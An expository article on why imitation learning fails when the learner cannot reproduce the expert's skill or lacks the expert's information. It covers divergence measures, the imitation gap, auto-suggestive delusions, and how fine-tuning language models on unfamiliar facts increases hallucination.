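Expert corrections give the learner more and better examples, but no number of examples can teach it an *unreproducible skill*, which is expert behavior that no policy available to the learner can match. This is different from a skill the learner hasn't learned yet. A robot that still drops a cup after ten demonstrations may pick it up reliably after a thousand, but if its gripper doesn't open as wide as the cup, more demonstrations won't teach it the expert's grip.

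Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, divide the gap between expert and learner into three errors. Finite-sample error comes from having too few demonstrations, optimization error from training that misses the best policy in the learner's policy class, and misspecification error from the expert's policy lying outside that class. More demonstrations reduce only the finite-sample error, so if a learner stops improving as the data grows, the expert may have a skill it cannot reproduce, or training may have failed to find the best policy in its class.

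Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, proved a guarantee of the same form as the one by Rohatgi and colleagues, with one term that more data can't reduce and one that it can. Let $L(\pi)$ be the learner-first KL divergence between the complete rollouts of a policy $\pi$ and those of the expert. After $n$ rollouts, their methods find a policy $\hat\pi$ that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, satisfies

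$$L(\hat\pi)\;\le\;C_{\text{app}}\,\min_{\pi\in\Pi}L(\pi)\;+\;C_{\text{est}}\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Because $C_{\text{app}}$ and $C_{\text{est}}$ don't depend on $n$, increasing the number of rollouts a hundredfold makes the second term a hundred times smaller and leaves the first unchanged.

A learner's body or speed may prevent it from copying the expert. A humanoid robot may be unable to jump high enough to dunk a basketball, and even two robots of the same model differ because of wear and manufacturing flaws. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, lists a low battery, a slippery floor and a heavier load as further causes. The expert may also have information that the learner lacks. For example, a driver may understand a hand gesture at an intersection that the car's software can't recognize, and an expert's written answer may depend on facts that a language model never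 learned. A small model may not have the capacity to represent a large one's policy. An expert may also get better at a task while doing it, which a learner with a fixed rule can't do.

A learner that can't reproduce the expert's behavior may still be able to do the task. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues point out that a robot unable to dunk could score with a layup, a shot from close to the basket that requires a much lower jump. But if the expert always dunks, the demonstrations contain no layups, so a robot that scores with layups is a poor copy by most measures of similarity.

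### The copycat and the blocks

In *Against mimicry*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that a faithful copy of a person will usually be impossible. The essay considers a "copycat", an AI system that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. Such a system is attractive because it seems never to do anything its user wouldn't do. Whether a faithful copy would be safe is a separate question.

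He first answers some objections he considers less serious. People don't have wheels or grippers, so it may be unclear what a person would do "in the AI's situation". He would have the person operate the machine by remote control, so that their outputs have the same format as the AI's. If the person sees more than the machine does, the AI can predict their behavior from its own sensor readings. A person may also be bad at the task, in which case the AI could copy a person who has help from another AI. Finally, predicting a person seems a roundabout way to solve a problem, but the predictor can use ordinary AI methods, such as a planning algorithm to work out which plan the person will follow.

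Christiano illustrates his main objection with an example in which a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds. The other 5% of the time, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can make the pile collapse almost exactly as the person does. We would like the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but Christiano argues that by many natural definitions, the best copy is a robot that fails every time.

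We can check this by assuming each attempt ends in a quick stack, a slow stack or a collapse. The person's probabilities are 0.95, 0 and 0.05. The robot never stacks quickly, but it can divide its attempts between slow stacks and collapses in any proportion. The table compares three such robots. Lower is better in every row except the first.

| Measure | Always fails | Stacks slowly 95% of the time, fails 5% | Always stacks slowly |
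|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that robot and person do the same thing | 5% | 0.25% | 0% |
| KL divergence, learner first | 3.00 | infinite | infinite |
| KL divergence, expert first | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Total variation | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |

The robot and the person can do the same thing only if both fail, so the robot that fails most scores best in the first row. A robot that always fails does what the person does one time in 20, so its learner-first divergence is $\ln 20$, about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the robot ever stacks slowly, which the person never does, the divergence is infinite.

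The expert-first divergence can't rank the three robots, because none of them stacks quickly and so it is infinite for all three. If each robot had the same tiny chance of a quick stack by luck, they would differ only in how much probability they gave to the person's failures, and always failing would again be best.

The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares each distribution with the average of the two:

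$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is never infinite. If the robot always fails, the average of its distribution and the person's is 47.5% quick stacks and 52.5% collapses. The person's divergence from this average is 0.54 and the robot's is 0.64, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is their mean, is 0.59. If the robot instead stacks slowly 95% of the time, it overlaps with the person only in their rare failures, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.66.

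*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It is 0.95 for both of the first two robots, so it gives no reason to prefer either. It also determines how often an ideal judge could tell the robot from the person after watching one attempt by one of them, chosen by a coin toss. The judge would be right 97.5% of the time with either robot, so by this measure they are equally hard to distinguish from the person. Christiano writes that always failing makes the robot hardest to distinguish, which is true if the judge instead states a probability and is scored by log loss. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how well an ideal judge can do under that scoring.

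### The measures that real methods use

Common imitation methods minimize these quantities. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) showed that behavior cloning minimizes the expert-first divergence and that DAgger minimizes an upper bound on total variation. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a classifier to tell the learner's behavior from the expert's and rewards the learner when the classifier mistakes its behavior for the expert's. It minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence, with an added term that encourages varied actions. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) showed that a related method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, minimizes the learner-first divergence.

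Behavior cloning probably wouldn't produce a robot that knocks over its blocks on purpose, because it usually copies individual motor commands rather than the outcomes of whole attempts. A slow robot trained this way would probably try to move as fast as the person did and topple the pile by accident every time.

Ke and colleagues recommend the learner-first divergence, which gives the worst ranking in the block example. They have in mind cases like the tree in the middle of the track, where this divergence makes a crude learner pick one side instead of often hitting the tree. It works there because the learner can reproduce one of the expert's good behaviors, whereas in the block example the learner can reproduce only the bad one.

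If the learner can mix its behaviors in any proportion, the policy that minimizes the learner-first divergence is the expert's distribution with everything the learner can't do removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to total 100%. Removing the quick stacks leaves only collapses. If the person also stacked slowly on 5% of attempts, as often as they failed, the robot would stack slowly half the time. For the robot to succeed 95% of the time, the person would have to stack slowly 19 times as often as they failed.

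Liu and colleagues' guarantee doesn't avoid the problem, because it requires the learner-first divergence to be finite for every policy in the class. This rules out any policy that sometimes has the robot stack slowly, and those are the only policies anyone would want. The condition is reasonable for a language model that gives every token some probability.

The choice of divergence often matters less when the learner can reproduce the expert. Ghasemipour and colleagues compared methods on simulated control tasks and concluded that the adversarial methods beat behavior cloning mainly because they match the expert's states as well as its actions, and less because of the direction of the divergence.

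### Deciding which differences matter

Suppose the engineer records only whether the blocks ended up stacked. The person's record is then 95% successes and 5% failures. A slow robot that succeeds 95% of the time matches it exactly, so every divergence in the table falls to zero. But to match, the robot must also fail 5% of the time. A robot that always succeeded would be a worse copy. Its total variation would be only 0.05, but its expert-first divergence would be infinite because the person sometimes fails and the robot never does.

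Now suppose the engineer records only how long each attempt takes, and that a collapse comes after two seconds. The person's attempts average 2.95 seconds. A robot that always fails averages 2 seconds, and a slow robot that succeeds 95% of the time averages 9.6. By this measure, the robot that always fails is much closer to the person. The demonstrations are the same in both cases, and nothing in them shows which record is right, so somebody has to decide which features of the behavior matter.

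Roboticists knew about this problem well before Christiano's essay. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2000), in *Learning How to Do Things with Imitation*, compared learning a dance with painting a wall. A dancer who reaches the right spot on the floor with the wrong steps has copied badly, but the order of a painter's brushstrokes doesn't matter. A learner who copied the painter's hand movements exactly but stood too far from the wall would leave it unpainted.

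One study examined the choice of what to copy using simulated chess pieces, whose different moves stand in for different bodies. A queen made a series of horizontal and vertical moves, and other pieces tried to copy it. Each imitator repeatedly made whichever move brought it closest to its next target square. The targets could be every square on the queen's path, the squares where its moves ended, or only its final square. A bishop couldn't reach the final square because it was the wrong color, but it visited all the squares of its own color along the path. A rook that aimed only for the final square skipped much of the queen's route.

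The imitators' distance measure also changed the result. Suppose a king is three squares directly below its target. If distance is the number of columns plus the number of rows, a step straight up reduces it from 3 to 2, but a diagonal step leaves it at 3. If distance is the larger of the two numbers, both steps reduce it to 2. With the first measure, the king kept close to the queen's route. With the second, it strayed from the route but still reached every target. Which king is the better copy depends on whether the route matters.

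An engineer could try to avoid the decision by comparing results under many possible goals. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues define the best policy the learner can carry out as

$$\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\big[J(\pi^\star,r)-J(\pi,r)\big],$$

where $\mathcal R$ is a set of candidate rewards and $J(\pi,r)$ is the policy's expected total for reward $r$. This is the policy with the smallest shortfall under whichever candidate reward makes it look worst. In the block example, if the only candidate is a reward of 1 for a finished stack, the best robot always stacks slowly and even outperforms the person.

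However, choosing the candidate rewards still involves that decision. Suppose a second candidate gives a reward of 1 whenever the attempt ends within five seconds, whether or not the blocks are stacked. If the robot stacks slowly with probability $q$, its shortfall is $0.95-q$ on the first reward and $q$ on the second. The larger shortfall is smallest at $q=0.475$. The best robot would therefore stack the blocks slowly a little under half the time and fail the rest of the time, which nobody would want.

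Another option is to choose the important features explicitly. Jessica Taylor (2016), in *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, suggested scoring rules that reward an imitator more for matching a person on some aspects of behavior than on others. This would also save effort on details that don't matter. But Taylor warns that it is unclear how safe such an imitator would be, since it could act dangerously wherever it departs from how a person would do the task.

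### Ways around the problem

If the robot is slow only because of its arm, having the person operate that arm solves the block problem, because the person will then stack slowly too in the demonstrations. This doesn't help if the learner is limited by its senses or its model. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give the example of a robot that can bring a peg close to a hole but can't insert it as a person would, because it has no sense of touch. Christiano also concedes that robots already do tasks a person would find very hard by remote control.

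The person can also change how they do the task. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes a game in which a person performs the task while trying to look like the AI, the AI tries to look like the person, and a second AI guesses which is which. In the block example, the person would learn that their speed gives them away and slow down to ten seconds, which would give the robot a successful attempt it could copy.

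*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* applies the idea to a video game in which a person sometimes collects a star that the AI can't learn to collect. A judge that checks for stars will push the AI to chase them, and the AI may finish with very few points even if it could have matched the person's score another way. The remedy is for the person to stop collecting stars. But this works only when the person and the AI can do the task in a similar way. Christiano notes that a person who can only walk and an AI that can only crawl have no way of moving in common.

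Christiano's most general reply is to stop copying and maximize something instead. A person could rate how well each action achieves what they intended, or the AI could infer the person's goal and pursue it. If the rater gave a quick stack 1, a slow stack 0.8 and a collapse 0, the robot would stack slowly every time and would not copy the failures. The ratings make explicit how much speed is worth. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano calls this approach sensible and the only one that researchers really understood at the time. But it gives up the main attraction of copying, because an AI that searches for high ratings may find actions its user would never take.

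A separate problem is that a copy of a person seems unable to do better than a person. Having the learner copy a person who has AI help is meant to solve this. Christiano suspects that demonstrations produced with such help could far exceed human ability. But better demonstrations are also harder to reproduce.

He later explained that this was the main reason for his argument against mimicry. He was thinking more about imitating an *amplified agent* than about robots and blocks. An example is a person who can hand parts of a problem to many copies of the current AI. Developers would train a new AI to imitate the person and the copies together, give the person copies of the new AI, and repeat. In each round, the demonstrator must be more capable than the AI the person started with, or copying it would gain nothing. A model of fixed size will eventually be unable to represent the next demonstrator,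 even if it could have copied an unaided person perfectly.

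## Experts who see more than the learner

Even a learner with unlimited capacity may be unable to copy its expert, because the expert may act on *privileged information*, which the learner won't have when deployed. Engineers often give experts such information on purpose. A program with the full map of a building can compute the shortest route to any room, so it can easily show a robot that will have only a camera the right action in millions of situations.

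The *imitation gap* is the difference between the expert's policy and the best copy a learner can make when it sees less than the expert. Weihs, Jain and colleagues introduced the term in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) and worked out what that best copy is.

### The average of the expert's actions

Let $f(s)$ be everything the learner observes in state $s$, including whatever it remembers. Several states may give the same observation $o$, and the learner has to act the same way in all of them. Weihs and colleagues proved that if the learner can represent every policy based on its observations, minimizing the log loss over unlimited data gives

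$$\hat\pi(a\mid o)=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi^\star(a\mid s)\;\big|\;f(s)=o\big].$$

In words, the learner copies the average of what the expert does across all the training situations that look alike to the learner. The proof is short. Write $\bar\pi(a\mid o)$ for the average on the right. The learner's expected log loss at observation $o$ is then

$$-\sum_a\bar\pi(a\mid o)\,\log\pi(a\mid o),$$

and a standard inequality shows that this sum is smallest when $\pi=\bar\pi$. For someone who only wants to predict the expert, the average is the ideal answer. It can be a terrible way to act.

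Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a game called Poisoned Doors. The first of four doors has a combination lock whose code never changes, so a player can find the code by trial and error. Opening that door earns 1. The other three doors are unlocked. In each round, one hides a reward of 2 and the other two each hide a penalty of 2.

An expert who knows where the reward is always opens that door and earns 2. The learner sees four closed doors each time and an expert who opens the second, third and fourth equally often. Its best copy therefore opens one of those three at random, and earns on average

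$$\frac{2-2-2}{3}=-\frac{2}{3}.$$

Without the expert's information, the best policy is to enter the code and earn 1. But the expert never touches the first door, so the log loss heavily penalizes any policy that does. The clone has a loss of 1.10, while a policy that enters the code 99% of the time and otherwise acts like the clone earns 0.98 but has a loss of 5.70. The 0-1 loss is no better, since always opening the second door minimizes it and also earns −2/3. DAgger doesn't help with the choice of door either, because the expert, when asked, names the door with the reward, and that door keeps changing.

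### Why the clone never explores

The expert in Poisoned Doors never has to find anything out, so the demonstrations contain no exploration for the learner to copy. Weihs and colleagues use a lighthouse example to show how this hurts the learner. A learner starts in the middle of a row of squares and has to reach a goal that is equally likely to be at either end. It can see only the squares next to it, while the expert knows where the goal is and walks straight there.

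Suppose each end is 10 squares from the middle. A sensible learner picks a direction, walks until it can see the end, and turns back if the goal isn't there. It reaches the goal in 19 steps on average. The clone instead picks left or right at random at every step until it sees an end, because the expert went left in half of the training situations that look the same to the clone and right in the other half. The clone takes 81 steps on average to see an end, and 91 in total to reach the goal.

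Weihs and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version of the search task, varying how far the expert and the learner could see. Learners trained to copy the expert came close to the best possible search time when both could see equally far. They did much worse when the expert could see even slightly farther, although the largest differences in sight did not always give the worst results.

### Treating one's own actions as evidence

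The lighthouse clone wanders because its training situations include every position in the row, whichever end the goal is at. Suppose it instead trains on the expert's actual walks and can remember its own steps. In those walks, a first step to the left always means the goal is on the left, so the clone learns to keep going in the direction it started. Its own first step is still equally likely to be left or right, but it then treats that step as evidence of where the goal is. Half the time it reaches the wrong end, where the expert never went.

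*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of error an *auto-suggestive delusion*. A good predictor treats an expert's action as evidence about what the expert knew. When the model chooses an action itself, its later predictions depend on that action as if the expert had chosen it, even though it provides no such evidence. For example, a language model that guesses the author of a paper may then treat its guess as evidence of who wrote it.

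A game with two slot machines shows how the error affects later choices. One machine pays out 60% of the time and the other 40%. The expert knows which is better and plays it 90% of the time. A learner that doesn't know which is better tries machine A and loses. The table shows the probability the learner then gives to A being the better machine, with and without counting its own choices as evidence.

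| | Own choices count as evidence | Only results count |
|---|---|---|
| Before playing | 50% | 50% |
| After one loss on A | 86% | 40% |
| After three losses in a row on A | 99.5% | 23% |

Losing makes the first learner more confident in A, because each new attempt counts as another recommendation from an expert. To see where the error enters, let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the result. The first learner computes

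$$p(\theta\mid a,o)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\,\pi^\star(a\mid\theta)\,p(o\mid a,\theta).$$

The middle factor is the chance that an expert who knew $\theta$ would have chosen $a$. It belongs in the formula when the expert acts. When the learner acts, its action is an *intervention*, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, and the factor drops out:

$$p(\theta\mid\mathrm{do}(a),o)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\,p(o\mid a,\theta).$$

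The learner can then guess $\theta$ at random according to these probabilities, do what the expert would do if the guess were right, and update on the result. This is Thompson sampling, a well-known method for balancing exploration against reward. Ortega and colleagues compared the two formulas on a game with five slot machines, running each formula three times for 20 rounds. With the first formula, one run played the same wrong machine in 19 rounds, although it paid out only five times, and another run mostly played a different wrong machine. With the second, all three runs had settled on the best machine by the end. Six runs are too few to measure the difference reliably, but the calculation above explains the pattern.

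Removing the delusion doesn't make the learner explore in ways the expert never needed to. In Poisoned Doors, a learner using Thompson sampling would guess which door hides the reward, open it, and still earn −2/3 on average. It would never enter the code, because an expert who knew where the reward was wouldn't either. The correction helps in problems like slot machines, where the kind of action an expert takes also gives the learner information and a mistake does little harm.

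Training a model to follow the second formula also requires more than recordings. Ortega and colleagues have the learner act while an expert who knows the hidden fact states what they would have done. Training compares the learner's prediction with the expert's answer, but the rollout continues from the learner's action. This method closely resembles DAgger, but DAgger's advantage over behavior cloning shrinks as the learner's copy becomes exact, whereas the bias from a hidden fact remains no matter how flexible the model is or how much data it has.

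Recordings alone can't replace the expert here. If the learner chooses machine B in a game where the expert chose A, the recording doesn't show what B would have paid. A recording of another game in which the expert chose B doesn't help, because B was probably the better machine in that game. The engineer therefore needs either an expert to consult or assumptions about what the expert might have known. Ortega and colleagues add that the problem is negligible when the learner's observations soon reveal the hidden fact.

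### Expecting someone else's mistakes

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a related error in models that learn from many different players, where the hidden fact is who is playing.

In their example, a player chooses a heart or a diamond three times. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next. Starting with a diamond wins if the next two choices are also diamonds and loses otherwise. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random, and then has to act as a player who wins. Of the random players' games, a quarter are wins that start with a heart and an eighth are wins with three diamonds, so the model starts with a heart two thirds of the time. Yet if it started with a diamond, it would always win, because every winner who starts with a diamond plays two more.

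Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*. The model chooses its first card as if a random player would choose the rest, so it wins two thirds of its games when it could win all.

Their remedy is to let the model play, keep the games it wins, and retrain it on those. In the card game, each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, so the chance rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and exceeds 99% after eight rounds. They proved that the process converges to an optimal policy in any task with finitely many states, actions and steps, as long as success is all-or-nothing and the starting model gives every action some probability. This is no longer pure imitation, because someone has to record which games the model won.

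A small model trained on every possible game of tic-tac-toe, which then acted as a winner, scored 0.71 against a random opponent when it moved first, counting a draw as half a win. Two rounds of retraining raised the score to 0.83 but did not clearly reduce the model's measured incoherence.

Douglas and colleagues also used retraining against auto-suggestive delusions in a padlock game, where the experts knew a code that the model could only partly learn. The model predicted that its guesses would open the lock, as the experts' attempts always had. Retraining it on its own attempts, with the failures labeled, cut the divergence between predicted and actual results from 1.39 to 0.18. Its predictions now reflected that it was guessing, but its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

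### When a copy can match the expert

Privileged information doesn't always matter. A driver might choose between two equally good lanes based on the song on the radio, which the learner can't hear. A clone that picks lanes at random in the same proportions does just as well.

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) gives an exact criterion for when a learner can be guaranteed to match the expert's reward on a single decision. It uses a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to their effects. The learner needs a set of observed variables $Z$ such that, once $Z$ is known, the expert's action is connected to the reward only through the action's effects. If such a set exists, a clone trained on $Z$ alone matches the expert's reward, even though nobody observes that reward. Without such a set, the diagram alone can't guarantee that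 any policy will match it.

The radio passes this test because the song affects the driver's choice but not how well the choice turns out. Zhang and colleagues describe a case that fails it, in which a learner studies highway driving from drone footage that doesn't show the tail light of the car in front. The light affects both what the driver does and what the driver should do. In their simplified version, the driver is right every time, while a learner that copies the driver is right half the time.

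More observations can make imitation worse, as in causal confusion, though for a different reason. In another highway test, the clone could also see whether a car on the left was braking. That car responds both to the hidden tail light and to the weather, which affects the reward. If it brakes while the tail light is off, bad weather is the more likely explanation. Among recordings where that car brakes, the expert's action is therefore linked to the weather through the tail light, but the clone's action isn't. Without this input, the clone's reward distribution almost exactly matched the expert's, with a difference of 0.002. With it, the difference was 0.29.

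Measured frequencies can sometimes show that a learner can match the expert even when the causal diagram alone rules this out. In one example, an expert who uses information hidden from the learner succeeds 82% of the time, and so does a learner that always takes the same action. But the method requires knowing the causal diagram, and it only aims to match the expert. In Poisoned Doors, it would correctly show that the learner can't copy the expert perfectly, but it wouldn't suggest entering the code.

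### Copying only what is predictable

If the learner can earn rewards during training, it can copy the expert in some situations and learn by trial and error in the rest. This is the idea behind ADVISOR, the method that Weihs and colleagues propose. It trains an auxiliary policy purely by imitation, using only what the learner sees, and weights the two kinds of learning by how well this policy predicts the expert:

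$$w\cdot(\text{imitation loss})+(1-w)\cdot(\text{reinforcement learning loss}),\qquad w=e^{-\alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\star\|\pi_{\text{aux}})}.$$

For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, $w$ is the probability the auxiliary policy gives to the expert's action, raised to the power $\alpha$. With $\alpha=4$, the auxiliary policy gives the expert's door a probability of 1/3 at the choice of doors, so $w$ is 0.01 and the learner relies on rewards. Where the auxiliary policy predicts the expert's action with a probability of 0.99, $w$ is 0.96 and the learner copies the expert.

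The table shows average rewards on Poisoned Doors and on two small mazes with lava. In the dark maze, the learner sees nothing until it switches on the light, which the expert never does because it has the map. Each figure is the expected best result from ten random choices of training settings.

| Task | Reinforcement learning | Imitation | Both, without adaptive weights | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
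| Poisoned Doors | 0 | −0.59 | −0.17 | 1 |
| Lava maze | 0 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Dark lava maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

The usual compromise is to start with imitation and then switch to reinforcement learning, but this works badly in Poisoned Doors. The learner first has to unlearn its habit of opening the unlocked doors and then find a ten-digit code by luck. ADVISOR presumably copied the code from the expert, since the right digits are always the same once the learner has chosen the first door.

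Weihs and colleagues designed several of these tasks to show the problem, and ADVISOR's advantage was smaller in realistic simulated homes. It reached a given position in 88% of attempts, compared with 79% for reinforcement learning. When the robot had to find a type of object, ADVISOR was well ahead early in training but finished slightly behind reinforcement learning, at 30% compared with 32%.

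ADVISOR needs a reward signal and an expert, such as a route-planning program, that can label the learner's own situations. A predictable action can also be unsafe to copy. Suppose an expert driver can see around a blind corner and slows down only when there is an obstacle, which happens on one trip in 100. The expert's action is then 99% predictable, so ADVISOR would mostly copy it, and the learner would take the corner at full speed, even though a driver who can't see around it should slow down every time.

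### Exploring without a reward signal

Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, deal with the case where nobody can supply rewards. In their example game, a player who opens one of two doors either finds gold and gains 10 points or finds a tiger and loses 100. Listening at the doors first loses 1 point and, in the simplest version, reveals where the tiger is. The expert already knows and never listens, so a clone of the expert opens a door at random and scores −45 on average. A player who listens first scores 9.

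Their method first infers from the demonstrations which outcomes the expert values, taking into account that the expert knew the hidden fact. The engineer then specifies which actions count as exploration and roughly how large a penalty they carry. Finally, the agent practices in a simulator, tracking how likely each possibility is, and learns the policy with the highest expected reward given that uncertainty.

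The agent learned to listen, but how long it listened depended on the value the engineers assigned to listening. When that value was almost as high as the gold's, the agent listened for longer and found the gold more often, but when the two were equal, it never opened a door. Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge that the demonstrations can't determine the right value, because they don't show what is safe to explore. The method also requires a simulator with realistic odds for each hidden fact. In the experiments, the agent received the exact rule for updating those odds, which a real task wouldn't provide.

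### Changing what the expert sees or shows

Engineers who train the expert themselves can prevent the gap. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, point out that no gap arises if the expert's action depends only on what the learner can also observe. They train two encoders, which turn the expert's and the learner's observations into lists of numbers. The training makes the two lists match when they describe the same moment and differ when they don't, so the lists should keep mainly what both can see. The expert is then trained by reinforcement learning on its encoded observations, and the learner uses the same policy with its own encoder.

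Rewards must not affect the encoders, because the expert's private information would then leak back in. In several simulated environments, RAIL outperformed competing methods and reinforcement learning from the learner's raw observations. It still needs a reward and can't retrain a human expert.

When the experts are people, engineers can instead hide information from them. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) asked people to insert pegs with a remotely controlled robot arm while a mask hid the shape of the hole in the camera images. The operators had to search for the right fit, so their demonstrations included the exploration that informed experts leave out. A learner trained on these demonstrations with the unmasked images did better on new shapes than one trained to imitate operators who had seen everything. The study aimed to help learners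 handle new tasks, rather than to help a learner that sees less than its expert.

An expert can also keep the extra information and use it without revealing it. In *Better Than Your Teacher*, Choudhury and Sodhi (2024) had a large language model correct a smaller one on household tasks in a text-based game, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The teacher knew where everything was but had instructions not to reveal this. It could recommend checking the places where mugs usually are, rather than sending the student straight to the mug.

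Choudhury and Sodhi varied how freely the teacher used information that the student lacked. The student completed 66% of unfamiliar tasks before receiving any corrections. Corrections from a teacher that used very little of the extra information raised this to 73%, and corrections from one that used a moderate amount raised it to 91%. When the teacher used the information freely, the student's success rate fell to 5%.

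## Language models trained on answers they could not have produced

A person who writes sample answers for a language model also has privileged information, namely everything they know that the model never learned. Engineers can't easily hide this knowledge from the writer the way they can mask part of a camera image, and the writer may not notice which sentences depend on it.

### Copying people who know more

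In 2021, the AI researcher Leo Gao argued that behavior cloning makes language models confident at the wrong times. People ask about things they don't know, so a writer who has more knowledge than the model asks fewer questions than the model should. The model learns to ask as rarely as the writer did. Where the writer relied on a fact the model lacks, the model guesses and continues as if the guess were knowledge.

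This averaging happens whenever an expert has information the learner lacks. The clone makes each guess with the same probability it assigns to that guess being correct.

Suppose the writers always know where the people they describe were born, but for one person the model can only narrow the birthplace down to four equally likely towns. The model imitates the writers best by naming each town a quarter of the time and never saying "I don't know", because no writer did. This gives a log loss of 1.39. Answering "I don't know" 90% of the time and guessing otherwise would raise the loss to 3.69, so training discourages the honest answer. If a reader gains 1 point from a right answer and loses 1 from a wrong one, the reader loses half a point on average from a guess and would lose nothing from "I don't know".

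If the model knows more than the writer, it makes the opposite error. It asks for information it doesn't need, then ignores its extra knowledge to match the writer's decision. Gao thought this less dangerous, though it wastes effort and may lead people to underestimate the model. Errors can also arise when the model and the writer have the same information but different skills. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the person it copies will use a calculator too rarely.

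Engineers could in theory put everything the writer knows into the prompt, but in practice they will leave something out, and the model will guess without any sign that it is guessing. Gao expected more capable models to have the same problem, because copying never rewards a model for recognizing its limits. Reinforcement learning can, but someone has to specify a reward that captures what people want. Gao hoped for a compromise that would penalize a model only slightly for changing its level of confidence and heavily for departing from the clone in any other way.

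### Training on unfamiliar facts

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) reports an early controlled test of a related conjecture, that unfamiliar facts in the training answers make a model state more falsehoods. The researchers first had to establish what the model, Google's PaLM 2-S, already knew. They asked it each question with ten different sets of example questions and answers, and for each set collected its most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was right, and as highly known if all ten of the most probable answers were right.

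They then fine-tuned the model on question-answer pairs with varying shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them it did worse on test questions about other facts. A simple formula described the relationship well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)}=36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ is the number of known facts the model has learned to reproduce, as a share of the whole training set, and $u$ is the same for unknown facts. Suppose half the training facts are unknown. A model that has learned only the known half scores 40.6%, and one that has learned everything scores 36.4%.

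The table shows accuracy after training on a single kind of fact. Early stopping means stopping after five to ten passes through the data, when accuracy on separate validation questions was highest.

| Facts in the training data | All test questions: early stopping | All test questions: 50 passes | Highly known facts: early stopping | Highly known facts: 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
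| Sometimes answered correctly | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Rarely answered correctly | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After the model memorized facts it hadn't known, its accuracy on questions it had reliably answered before fell by 40 percentage points. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, and so did removing the unknown facts from the data. The model did best after training on facts it sometimes got right, rather than only on the facts it knew best.

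### Why the model loses facts it knew

Gao's argument doesn't explain this loss, because a habit of guessing shouldn't by itself make the model wrong about facts it already knows. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, looked for another cause. They fine-tuned a small model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts it had known beforehand. Accuracy on those peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. It didn't fall when the training data contained only known facts.

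To find out why, they taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had names built from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. Learning a million realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, but learning a million random identifiers lowered it by no more than 4. With 10,000 places, the drop in accuracy grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more like real ones.

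Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. The network represents each subject as a list of numbers $k$, and similar names have similar lists. One training step on a new subject $j$ changes the scores of the possible answers for an old subject $h$ in proportion to

$$\eta\,\langle k_j,k_h\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training step and the brackets measure how far the two lists overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan toward Greece, whereas learning the same about a random identifier barely affects Milan.

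Their main remedy was to save a copy of the model after one pass over the known facts, then penalize the model in later training when its output probabilities differed from the copy's. This reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. They call this self-distillation, but the saved copy has no hidden information, unlike the teacher in the similarly named method described below. Another remedy was to adjust only the network's attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. That kept accuracy on old facts at 93%, compared with 78% for ordinary fine-tuning, but the model learned only 1% of the new facts. Both remedies also worked on 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, cutting the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7 and 0.9 respectively.

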